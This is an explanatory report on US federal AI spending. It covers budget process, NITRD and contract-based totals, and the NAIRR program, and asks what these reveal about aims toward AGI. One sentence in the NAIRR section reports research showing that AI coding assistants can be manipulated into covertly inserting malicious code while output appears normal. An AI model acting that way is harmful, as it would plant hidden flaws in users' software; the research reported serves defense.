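# Federal AI budgets and what they show about US government aims for artificial general intelligence

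## How is federal AI money decided, and what could it reveal?

The United States government pays for artificial intelligence (AI) out of many separate budgets. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gives grants to university researchers, the Department of Energy runs supercomputers at its national laboratories, the Pentagon buys AI software, and the Commerce Department subsidizes chip factories. Congress sets most of these amounts in yearly laws, after the President proposes figures for every agency.

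American officials often say that the country must win in AI. They could mean building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the mental range of a person, but they could equally mean developing better weapons, faster science or a strong chip industry. Budgets offer some evidence of which aims they have in mind, because money spent on one purpose cannot be spent on another and public documents record most of these choices.

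### What "general" means

AGI is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work, rather than in one field. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat champions at the board game Go, is narrow AI because it plays only Go. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) cites it as an example of "virtuoso" narrow AI, meaning that it performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure narrow systems if the context changes even a little.

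*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable in nearly any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001.

Researchers still disagree about how to measure artificial general intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take a well-educated adult as the standard. They score ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also use ten faculties but compare a system with a sample of the adult population. A system above the median on all ten would match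 at least half of the people tested on each faculty. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard, arguing that human cognition is not really general, and favors measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. Others treat generality as a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale based on the range of tasks a system has mastered.

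This dispute matters less for reading a budget than it may seem, because under any of these definitions a program that finds tumors in scans is narrow, while a program to make one model learn unfamiliar work in many fields aims at generality. Programs between these two are harder to classify, and official terms help little. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the yearly defense policy law, mentions AGI several times but never defines it. Program titles have also become a poor guide, since a September 2026 order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) notes that the new term usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

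### One dollar, from request to payment

The money NSF committed to AI research in fiscal year 2026, which began on October 1, 2025, went through a budget process that starts about eighteen months before the year opens. *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (Saturno 2023), a guide from Congress's own research service, describes the usual steps. The agency drafts an estimate and sends it in late summer or early fall to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the President. OMB returns its decisions in a "passback", which the agency may appeal. The President then sends Congress one budget request for the whole government. By then the White House has already overruled some of what the agencies wanted, so the request is better evidence of the President's priorities than of NSF's.

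The President's budget request has no legal force. According to the engineering society ASME, in *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, the President requested $3.9 billion for NSF for fiscal 2026 and Congress enacted $8.75 billion. Quoting that request as spending would understate NSF's funding by more than half. The fiscal 2027 request is similar, at about $4.0 billion.

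Congress creates and funds programs through two kinds of law. An authorization creates an agency or program and defines what it may do. It may also cap later funding, but it provides no money for programs that depend on yearly funding. An appropriation provides the legal power to spend. Congress may leave an authorized program unfunded, and it sometimes funds programs whose authorization has lapsed. The defense law that names AGI is an authorization, and its AGI section orders the Pentagon to set up a committee but specifies no funding amount.

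Appropriations normally come in twelve bills a year. A draft transportation and housing bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), for example, would give the Secretary of Transportation's office $202,366,400 for "necessary expenses", available until September 30, 2028. The stated purpose is often this broad, because a single account can cover all of an agency's research or all of its running costs. Congress usually puts the details in the committee reports that accompany a bill, so an AI program may have no line of its own in the law.

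Once the appropriation passes, NSF can award a grant. The award is an obligation, a legal commitment to pay. The outlay comes when the Treasury sends the money, which may be much later for a multiyear project. Saturno explains that Congress controls the power to commit money far more directly than the timing of payments, and that one year's outlays include money from earlier years' laws. A new data center could therefore appear as a large appropriation in one year and modest outlays over the next several.

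Agencies can usually move money between activities within an account, often after notifying Congress, but they need specific legal authority to move it between accounts. The President may ask Congress to cancel an appropriation and withhold the money for 45 days, but must release it if Congress does not agree in that time. The process can be less orderly in practice. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) described the use of that year's money as in flux, after reports of terminated grants, frozen funds and staff cuts.

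### Stopgaps and side doors

Congress often misses the October 1 deadline and passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that lets agencies keep spending, usually at last year's rate. These laws typically bar "new starts", projects that had no money the year before, but can make exceptions, known as anomalies, for chosen programs. An agency that wanted to begin a large AI program would generally have to wait or get an anomaly, so a flat budget in those months is weak evidence that the agency lacks interest in AI.

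The fiscal 2027 budget is still unsettled as of early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, reported that the House approved a stopgap continuing resolution on September 1, a month before the fiscal year began, that runs to December 11. The Senate Appropriations Committee did not publish its last five draft bills until November 16 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The two chambers had not completed the twelve yearly bills by November 30, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, judged another continuing resolution the most likely outcome, perhaps lasting into February or March. For now, a fiscal 2027 figure from the yearly bills is a request, a pending proposal or a stopgap rate.

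Congress can also provide money outside the yearly bills through reconciliation, a special procedure for changing tax and spending laws to fit a budget plan that both chambers have adopted. Reconciliation limits Senate debate to 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass a bill that would otherwise need three-fifths of senators to end debate. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the fiscal 2026 request would raise defense research and development (R&D) by 23%, to $112.9 billion. But that request included $37.1 billion from a reconciliation law, without which it would have cut defense R&D by 18%. An AI total drawn only from the yearly bills could miss such money, while including it may make a one-time infusion look like a lasting commitment.

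### Research money and procurement

Research spending and procurement spending are evidence of different things. OMB's definitions, which the Congressional Research Service reproduces, divide research and development by purpose. Basic research seeks new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena and excludes work directed toward a specific application. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes. A study of why neural networks generalize would be basic research. Work on getting them to read damaged medical records would be applied research, and turning the result into a working hospital system would be experimental development.

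Procurement is the purchase of goods and services for use, such as ten thousand subscriptions to a commercial chatbot. Such a purchase shows that the agency wants what the product can do now. Even if the chatbot is the most general system on sale, buying it gives little evidence of whether anyone in government wants a more general system to exist, although the revenue may help the seller build one. Research funding is better evidence of an AGI aim because it pays for work on something that nobody has yet.

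Federal budget tables do not separate R&D from other spending consistently. Since fiscal 2017, OMB has left "non-experimental" development out of its R&D totals, but the Pentagon puts such work under two of its own development categories. The same software project can therefore appear as development in a Pentagon table but be missing from the government-wide R&D total. The R&D totals do include equipment and buildings for research, so buying a supercomputer can count as R&D spending.

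### Inferring aims from choices

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want from what they choose. Paul Samuelson introduced the approach in a 1938 paper on consumer theory, as a way to study demand without measuring satisfaction. If a shopper buys basket *x* at prices *p* when basket *y* would have cost no more (*p·x* ≥ *p·y*), the shopper has revealed a preference for *x* over *y*. Consistency then requires that if the shopper buys *y* at other prices *q*, basket *x* must have been unaffordable (*q·x* > *q·y*). A shopper who breaks this rule has changed tastes, made a mistake or never had stable preferences. The inference depends on knowing what else the shopper could have bought.

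Daniel McFadden, an economist who later won a Nobel prize for work on choice among distinct options, applied the idea to government. McFadden (1975), in *The revealed preferences of a government bureaucracy, theory*, developed a method for inferring the implicit rule an organization acts as if it follows from the decisions it makes. The companion study, McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, used the method to study how the California Division of Highways chose freeway routes. The study tested what form of cost-benefit analysis the agency used, how the agency implicitly valued indirect costs and benefits, and whether political factors influenced its choices.

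The statistical model gives each possible route *i* a score *V*<sub>i</sub>, which is a weighted sum of features such as construction cost and the number of homes in its path. The probability of choosing that route is exp(*V*<sub>i</sub>) divided by the sum of exp(*V*<sub>j</sub>) over all the available routes. The analyst looks for the weights that make the agency's actual decisions most probable. If the weight on one lost home is 50,000 times the weight on one dollar of cost, the agency has acted as if a home were worth $50,000, even if its engineers say something different at public hearings.

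The words "as if" matter here because the method finds a rule that fits the decisions, and another motive might have produced the same decisions. The method was also applied under favorable conditions, to one agency that repeatedly made the same type of decision among alternatives an analyst could list. A search for an AGI aim in the federal budget has none of these advantages. There are few relevant decisions, and there is seldom a public record of the programs that officials considered and dropped.

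The budget is also the work of many people. Saturno writes that there is no single "budget process" through which all decisions pass, and the Congressional Research Service similarly says that research money has no central source. NSF's $3.9 billion request and $8.75 billion appropriation cannot both reflect what "the government" wanted. Even when each voter has consistent preferences, a vote can produce inconsistent results. Suppose three lawmakers rank chips, grants and military software. The first prefers chips to grants to software, the second prefers grants to software to chips, and the third prefers software to chips to grants. Majorities then favor chips over grants, grants over software, and software over chips. The committee would fail Samuelson's test of rationality even though each member would pass it.

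Habit also complicates what budgets can reveal. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964) that nobody can reconsider every program every year, so officials accept most of last year's budget as a base and fight over small changes to it. He, Otto Davis and Michael Dempster later wrote this idea as an equation in which an agency's request equals a fixed multiple of its last appropriation plus a random disturbance. Recent congressional figures for civilian science agencies fit this pattern, but the President's do not. The table uses the Congressional Research Service's comparisons with fiscal 2025.

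| Agency | Change in R&D the President requested, FY2026 | Change Congress enacted in regular appropriations, FY2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | −55% | −3% |
| National Institutes of Health | −41% | +1% |
| NASA | −34% | −2% |
| Department of Energy (selected R&D activities in the enacted column) | −16% | −0.4% |

The columns do not cover exactly the same accounts, but that hardly explains gaps this large. If Congress mostly renews what it funded before, an old AI program's funding level reflects decisions made years ago. A new budget line, or a sharp change from past funding, is better evidence of what current officials want.

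### Sorting the lines

The four-way test sorts each budget line by what the money buys: general capability, an application, infrastructure, or measurement and oversight. The examples below are invented.

An example of funding for general capability would be giving a national laboratory $3 billion to train a single model that must learn unfamiliar jobs in engineering, law and medicine without being redesigned for each.

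**Application.** The Forest Service receives $40 million for a system that spots wildfire smoke in satellite pictures.

**Infrastructure.** An agency spends $600 million on a computing center that researchers in any field may apply to use.

**Measurement and oversight.** A standards office receives $15 million to test whether commercial models help people to make weapons.

Infrastructure will be the hardest spending to classify. The hypothetical computing center could train a general model, forecast storms or do both. Under the test, it is classed as computing because that is what the appropriation pays for. It moves to general capability only if the program's own documents commit a substantial share of the machine to building a general system. Without that rule, any large computer would count as an AGI project, and the category would be useless. A mixed program should be split between categories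 where its documents give separate sums.

A budget line would be evidence of an AGI aim if its stated goal, technical milestones and funding all fit an effort to build a general system. The goal should describe broad ability, whether or not the text uses the term AGI. The milestones should test that breadth, for instance by comparing a system with adults on tasks new to the system, across all ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list. The amount of funding should bear some relation to the cost of training the most capable models.

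The conditions must all be met together because each is easy to meet alone. Section 1535 names AGI, but the committee it creates is for planning and oversight. The committee must forecast, assess adversaries, write policy, and estimate the money, staff and infrastructure AI will require, with a report due by January 31, 2027. A small grant could set very general milestones and still only be exploring an idea, and a huge sum might fund only weather forecasting.

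Milestones confined to one field, contracts for finished products, and sums far too small for the stated goal would all be evidence against an AGI aim. A recorded refusal to fund AGI would be stronger evidence. If the White House requested money to build a general system and Congress removed it while funding other AI work, Congress would be acting much like Samuelson's shopper, who leaves an affordable basket on the shelf. The request would still be evidence of the White House's aims. The mere absence of AGI funding from public budgets is weaker evidence, because some budgets are secret and officials who want AGI may think private money makes public money unnecessary.

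## How much does the federal government spend on AI?

The federal government has no single figure for its spending on AI. The closest to an official total is the President's fiscal 2026 request of $2.8 billion, which covers only AI research and development. Other published totals run as high as $91.8 billion, mostly because analysts count different things.

### How agencies build the official count

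The research figure comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program, which coordinates federal computing research and grew out of a 1991 law. The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, publishes the program's figures each year as a "supplement" to the President's budget. Federal Budget IQ's *R&D in IT and Artificial Intelligence Resources and Focus Areas* points out that the supplement is an accounting exercise, not a request for extra money.

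Agencies sort their computing research into twelve program areas, such as robotics, cybersecurity and large-scale data management. AI had no area of its own until an executive order required a standard count of AI research across the government. NITRD and the agencies then created an AI area, and NITRD has reported AI totals since the fiscal 2020 budget request.

"Core AI" is research mainly about AI, such as general methods for machine vision, most machine learning, and chips designed for neural networks. The "AI crosscut" is the AI portion of projects that are mainly about something else. For example, it includes only the AI portion of a project listed under robotics. The fiscal 2026 request was $1,834 million for core AI and $989 million for the crosscut, which add up to the $2.8 billion. NITRD warns that its program-area tables include only work directly focused on AI, so the AI program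 area shows only $1.8 billion.

NITRD also describes the count as "nondefense", which is misleading because the agency list includes the Army, the Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Military offices accounted for about $650 million of the $3.1 billion AI total for fiscal 2023. The label matters when comparing sources. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, put nondefense AI research at $1.8 billion in the fiscal 2023 request, while NITRD's enacted total for that year was $2.9 billion. Military research explains only part of that gap. The rest must come from comparing a request with an enacted sum, or from differences in counting.

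### The sums by agency

The newest figures are in the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026), published in May 2026, the eighth month of the fiscal year it covers. The table gives each agency's total for core AI and the crosscut, in millions of dollars. The "actual" figures for 2024 show the final legal authority to commit money, not payments. The 2025 estimates are based on enacted appropriations.

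| Agency | FY2024 actual | FY2025 estimated | FY2026 requested | Core AI within the FY2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 | 172 |
| National Science Foundation | 825 | 890 | 517 | 412 |
| Department of Energy, including its nuclear weapons agency | 468 | 646 | 531 | 396 |
| Pentagon, excluding DARPA | 483 | 531 | 394 | 340 |
| DARPA | 322 | 324 | 242 | 242 |
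| Department of Agriculture | 109 | 111 | 99 | 92 |
| ARPA-H, a health research agency modeled on DARPA | 136 | 158 | 50 | 8 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 52 | 56 | 54 | 48 |
| All others | 247 | 211 | 187 | 125 |
| **Total** | **3,911** | **4,191** | **2,823** | **1,834** |

A medical agency funds the most AI research in this count, and more than three-quarters of the AI money it requested is for projects mainly about something else. DARPA reports no AI spending on projects of that kind.

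The request would have cut both AI research and computing research as a whole by 33% from the 2025 estimate. Computing research would have fallen from $11.6 billion to $7.8 billion, with AI's share staying at 36%. Within AI, the crosscut would have fallen by 46% and core AI by 22%, so the White House protected dedicated AI research somewhat better than the rest of computing. Electronics was the only program area that would have grown, with DARPA's part rising from $731 million to $1,001 million.

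Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reports that the administration's budget request urged Congress to keep AI and quantum funding at NSF at current levels. But in the supplement, funding for NSF's core AI research falls by a quarter, from $549 million to $412 million. The administration may have been referring to a narrower set of programs.

The National Science and Technology Council cautions that the 2026 figures may not reflect final spending after Congress passed full-year appropriations. Congress rejected most of the proposed research cuts, so the final AI figure for 2026 will probably be well above $2.8 billion.

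### Has AI research funding grown?

Successive supplements give the following AI totals, in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Enacted or estimated | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | 2.91 |
| 2023 | – | 2.95 | 3.12 |
| 2024 | 3.09 | 2.98 | 3.91 |
| 2025 | 3.32 | 4.19 | – |
| 2026 | 2.82 | – | – |

The older figures come from NITRD and the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024). They leave out one-time supplemental funds, which never exceeded $85 million a year, while the 2024 actual and 2025 estimate include such funds. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* shows that combined funding for unclassified computing and AI research grew by $2.8 billion, or about 6% a year, from fiscal 2021 to the 2025 request.

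Part of the jump in fiscal 2024 came from a change in how NIH counts AI research. In the 2024 supplement, NIH classed 30.5% of its data management research as AI in each of the three years. In the 2026 supplement, it classed 40.3% as AI, again in every year. These constant shares suggest that NIH applies a fixed percentage rather than assessing each project. Between the two supplements, the fiscal 2024 figure for the AI part of this research rose by $136 million, while the figure for the research as a whole rose by only $18 million.

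The council gives two reasons for the apparent drop in 2026. Final sums in high-priority areas tend to exceed requests, because agencies receive and fund more proposals than they planned for, and the administration is pushing for efficiency. The figures give the first reason some support, since the 2024 actual and the 2025 estimate were each about 26% above that year's request. It is therefore fairer to compare requests, and President Trump's for 2026 is 15% below President Biden's for 2025. The real cut may be larger, because the 2026 request uses the higher NIH percentage.

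### "Complements industry investments"

The supplement also contains a short statement of purpose. Federal AI research, in the council's words, "intentionally complements industry investments" in order to help the country dominate AI, compete economically and strengthen its security. The council lists six focus areas:

- next-generation AI research, including basic abilities such as perception, learning, planning and reasoning
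- collaboration between people and AI systems
- security and resilience, including ways to interpret and control AI systems
- datasets, testbeds and training resources for researchers and companies
- standards, benchmarks and methods of evaluation
- partnerships with industry and other countries

Next-generation research is the area closest to general capability. Hendrycks and colleagues score reasoning and visual perception, among other abilities, to measure progress toward AGI. But a warehouse robot also needs to perceive its surroundings and plan a path, so research on these abilities isn't necessarily meant to produce a general system. The council's description of the AI program area does not include the term AGI.

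The supplement breaks down funding by agency and program area, but not by the six focus areas. The $1.8 billion requested for core AI is therefore a rough upper limit for next-generation research. The true figure must be much lower, because core AI also covers security, standards and datasets, and includes $92 million at the Department of Agriculture and $51 million at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

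The word "complements" could be read in two ways. Companies already pay to train the largest general-purpose models, so a government that wants to complement them would leave that work to them, which makes the statement evidence against a federal project to build AGI. But a government could also complement industry by funding basic research that companies neglect, such as new ways for machines to learn, and some of that research might later help a company build AGI. The statement is better evidence about who officials expect to build the most capable systems than about whether they want those systems built.

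### Money outside the research count

NITRD counts spending on research and development, so it leaves out most of what the government pays for finished technology. A missile with AI guidance, for example, is a weapons purchase, so the count excludes most of the money the Pentagon requests for autonomous weapons.

The NITRD total also excludes ordinary purchases of AI, such as a department's payments for a chatbot service. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes agencies buying AI as software or, increasingly, as a service in which the vendor continually supplies results. In some cases, a company offered AI when the agency had not asked for it.

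The AI total also excludes subsidies for chip factories, which support manufacturing, and nearly all chip research. The fiscal 2026 request included $1,071 million for electronics research, but agencies classed only $2.3 million of that as AI. They assigned to AI $153 million of the $1,430 million for high-capability computing infrastructure and applications, so most spending on supercomputers is left out of the total, even if some of these machines could train AI models.

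Federal Budget IQ notes that the public count excludes classified programs. The National Security Agency and the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, both take part in NITRD, but neither has its own line in the budget tables. GAO worked with Pentagon officials to choose cases for its review from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. We can't use the length of that list to estimate how much spending the public count misses, because it doesn't show what the activities cost.

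### Counting grants and contracts

Some researchers add up what agencies have committed to individual awards. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), uses federal procurement data on contracts, grants and "other transaction agreements", which are deals outside the usual purchasing rules. It counts money committed to an award only from when AI work first appears in it, so that earlier, unrelated spending does not inflate the total.

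By this method, the government committed about $20.4 billion to AI between 2013 and 2024. It committed $5.9 billion in 2024, made up of $5.05 billion in grants, $0.69 billion in contracts and $0.12 billion in other agreements. The Pentagon accounted for 74% of the contracts and other agreements. The Department of Health and Human Services and NSF each provided about 40% of the grants.

Stanford's figures are much higher than NITRD's for some of the same research. NSF's share of the 2024 grants comes to about $1.9 billion, while NITRD's total for NSF in fiscal 2024 was $825 million. Stanford may be counting whole grants for which NSF reports only the AI portion to NITRD. Adding the two totals would count much of this research twice.

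Estimates of federal AI spending based on contracts are the largest and least stable. The Brookings Institution's *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) lists 1,743 new contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, which had a potential value of $91.8 billion. Pentagon contracts accounted for 98.9% of the potential value.

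Potential value is the most that agencies could pay if they used every option and placed every order a contract allows. Agencies had committed only about 8% of the $91.8 billion, so it is a poor measure of spending. Denford and colleagues also report that obligations rose 966% from their previous review, but that review covered about 20 months of contracts and the new one covers about 30, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

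These contracts probably include some ordinary information technology work with an AI component. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, a companion article by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, lists Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the vendors that dominate total contract value. These vendors mainly build software and provide technical services for agencies. None of them is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models.

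Two estimates of federal AI contract spending differ widely even though both rely on the Federal Procurement Data System. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*, by Deltek, a company that tracks government contracting, puts AI contract obligations for those three years at $5.6 billion. Stanford's figures for 2022 to 2024 add up to about $2.3 billion, even with other transaction agreements included. Stanford's years may not match Deltek's fiscal years, but a few months' difference could hardly explain a gap this large. The more likely cause is that Deltek and Stanford use different criteria for which contracts count as AI.

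GAO avoided that problem by not attempting a total. Its auditors examined 13 AI acquisitions and 44 related contracts and agreements at four agencies, chosen to cover different technologies and ways of buying. The sample helps explain how agencies buy AI, but GAO states that its findings do not generalize to the whole government.

### One program, several totals

Published totals differ most for defense. Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* found that the Pentagon requested $20.9 billion in fiscal 2025 for programs related to AI and machine learning. In the same request, NITRD counted $676 million for Pentagon AI research, including DARPA's, or about one-thirtieth as much.

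Most of this difference must come from which development programs count as AI and how much of each program is included. Weapons purchases account for little of it, because $19.8 billion of Deltek's total came from the Pentagon's research, development, test and evaluation account.

Suppose, for example, that the Navy requests $200 million to develop a sonar system, including $15 million for machine learning software to tell submarines from whales. The Navy reports the project to NITRD under data management, so none of the money counts as core AI, but the $15 million for machine learning counts toward the crosscut. An analyst who adds up the full budgets of AI-related defense programs counts all $200 million.

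The Navy then signs a contract worth up to $300 million and commits $40 million in the first year. If the contract description mentions AI, a keyword search will find $40 million in obligations and $300 million in potential value. If the contracting officer wrote "acoustic signal processing" instead, the search will miss the project. Each of these figures could be correct under its own rules, even though the AI software costs $15 million in every case.

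A count can also miss a real program. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports that the Pentagon requested $4.2 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in fiscal 2027, after no funding in the two previous years. A tally of the Pentagon's procurement requests would include that money, but NITRD's total would exclude it because it is procurement, and a tally of the yearly appropriations bills would exclude it because the Pentagon requested all of it through reconciliation. Contract counts would include the program only after the Pentagon signed contracts, and whether keyword searches found those contracts would depend on how officials described them.

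## What do the National Science Foundation and the National AI Research Resource pay for?

The National Science Foundation spends its AI money on university research grants, research institutes, training and shared computers. Its best-known AI program is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives American researchers and teachers access to computers, data and AI models that many of them could not otherwise afford. NAIRR is infrastructure, like the invented computing center in the earlier example, but private companies supply part of its computing.

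### From a $2.6 billion plan to a pilot

A federal task force published a plan for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2023. Most accounts put its proposed cost at about $2.6 billion over six years, or roughly $430 million a year. Antypas (2024) wrote in *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource* that NSF wanted NAIRR because many people who could contribute to AI research lack the necessary resources, which can be expensive and hard to navigate.

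NSF opened a much smaller pilot in January 2024. According to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, the pilot linked researchers with companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft and was due to expire in January 2026. The University of Arizona's *NAIRR Pilot Meeting 2025* (2025) counts 12 federal agencies and 26 private and academic partners working with NSF.

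On September 1, 2026, NSF announced an operations center to turn the pilot into a lasting program. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center under a five-year, $35 million award. The operations center will coordinate the organizations that supply computing, build a single web portal, and train and support users. Bruch does not list buying a new supercomputer among its tasks, and $7 million a year would not pay for a large one.

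The NSF award lasts five years, and NAIRR still depends on yearly appropriations, so Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) overstates what happened. Congress is considering bills that would give NAIRR a firmer legal basis. The House Science Committee's text of H.R. 2385 would define it in law, and a Senate bill summarized by Congress Docket would establish it in NSF within a year of enactment. These bills are authorizations, so passing them would not by itself provide money.

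### Getting time on a computer

Researchers apply to NAIRR for an "allocation", which is permission to use a certain amount of computing. Allocations follow a monthly cycle separate from NSF's grant competitions, according to Granted, a company that sells grant-writing tools. An allocation doesn't include money, so a chemist who received several weeks on a university supercomputer would still need a grant to pay a graduate student.

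Some of these machines existed before NAIRR. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* lists systems the agency already supported, including Delta, Frontera, Bridges-2 and Expanse. The operations center's portal is meant to let researchers find and request such resources in one place.

NSF usually describes NAIRR's size by the number of projects it supports rather than by chips or computing hours. NSF counted more than 800 research projects by the time it announced the operations center, while Bruch counts about 900 research teams and educators. These figures show wide demand, but they don't measure computing use, because a project could be a class exercise or a month of heavy computing.

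AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure* reports that Nvidia contributes a cloud allocation of at least four DGX nodes for at least one month. A DGX node is a server that generally holds eight AI chips, so the minimum is about 32 chips.

That is enough to train a small model or adapt a larger one, but far too little to train a frontier model. Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a reasonable rate for Nvidia's H100 chip. In a month of about 2.6 million seconds, the allocation provides

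32 × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × (2.6 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. That would take 32 chips about 50 years, or about 6,400 chips three months. Today's leading models need far more computing.

NSF is also building a much larger computer, Horizon, which will replace Frontera. Horizon will be the main computer of the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, led by the Texas center. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF asks for $81.45 million to continue building the facility, which it expects to cost about $40 million a year to run. NSF describes the facility as a key enabler of large-scale AI research that will help broaden access to AI resources across the country.

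Horizon could train much larger models than a typical NAIRR allocation allows. But NSF designed it for all of science and engineering, including physical simulations and urgent computing during emergencies, and chose 21 teams from different fields to help set its requirements. Training a frontier model would occupy a very large part of the machine for months. NSF's budget request does not propose such a major change of purpose.

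### What researchers do with it

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes five projects that give some idea of the program's range, although NSF presumably chose them to show the program at its best. Two are applications. The AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture is training a model to identify insects, weeds and plant diseases, using more than 134 million pairs of images and text. Researchers at the University of California San Diego are developing a model that helps plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer.

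Two other projects study the safety and workings of existing models. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette found a real risk that someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output still looked normal. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, will let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models.

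The fifth project is the most relevant to general intelligence. Researchers at Cornell University built KnotGym, a simulated 3D environment in which an AI system looks at pictures of rope and tries to tie, untie or change a knot. They trained and tested several kinds of AI, which did well at untying simple knots but worse as the knots became more complex. Spatial reasoning is part of most accounts of general intelligence, so a better score would be a small step toward it. But NSF presents the results as a guide for robotics and automation.

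### Cash and donated computing

Congress gives NAIRR little direct funding. The University of Colorado's summary of the fiscal 2026 appropriations law lists $30 million for the program. That is about 7% of the yearly average in the task force's plan and about 0.3% of NSF's budget.

MacKenzie, in *House passes approps bill boosting funding for NIST, NAIRR, BIS*, reports $30 million in "new appropriations" for NAIRR, which gives the impression of a large increase. The phrase could mean new money for the year rather than $30 million on top of an earlier sum, and MacKenzie describes a "major increase" only for NIST and BIS.

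The bill's history gives no sign of a sudden jump either. In July 2025, the Senate committee proposed $30 million for the pilot, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). Its companion *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) lists the House committee's figure as $25 million. Congress settled on the Senate committee's $30 million.

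The AI chapter of NSF's fiscal 2027 budget request gives no separate sum for NAIRR, and the column for fiscal 2026 AI funding is marked "TBD", although the request came out halfway through that year. Congress generally funds NSF by account, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* explains, so the $30 million is best read as an instruction to NSF about how to use part of its research money.

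Adding the $30 million to the $35 million for the operations center could count the same money twice, because NSF may pay for the center out of NAIRR's yearly funding. NAIRR also benefits from spending that would exist without it. An NSF (2026) presentation shows that the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which oversees NAIRR, spent $249 million on about 380 awards in fiscal 2025. That money supports shared computing for many fields, so counting all of it as NAIRR spending would greatly overstate the program's size.

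Companies mostly contribute services. Voltage Park, for example, agreed to provide cloud computing and expert support, according to NSF. These donations let researchers do more, but they are not federal spending. Their list price may also be well above what they cost the donor. They are better evidence of the companies' aims than of the government's, since a chipmaker may want students to learn on its hardware regardless of Congress's views on AGI.

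### The agency's AI budget

NAIRR is a small part of NSF's work on AI. The fiscal 2027 request includes $655 million for AI across the agency, compared with $965 million in NSF's plan for fiscal 2025. NSF reports lower figures to NITRD, including a 2025 total of $890 million, so the two series are not directly comparable.

The table shows the request in millions of dollars. The rows overlap and cannot be added together.

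| | FY2025 plan | FY2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of NSF, yearly appropriations | 8,826 | 3,963 | −55% |
| AI, across the agency | 965 | 655 | −32% |
| Quantum information science | 365 | 231 | −37% |
| Biotechnology | 413 | 249 | −40% |
| Advanced materials and manufacturing | 579 | 176 | −70% |
| Computing directorate, all subjects | 933 | 346 | −63% |
| Research within the computing directorate | 744 | 237 | −68% |
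| AI within the innovation directorate | 113 | 72 | −36% |

AI would lose less funding than the other priority fields, and its share of NSF's budget would rise from 11% to 17%. The White House evidently values AI more than most of what the agency does. But it would still cut AI funding by almost a third, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to reach AGI through university research.

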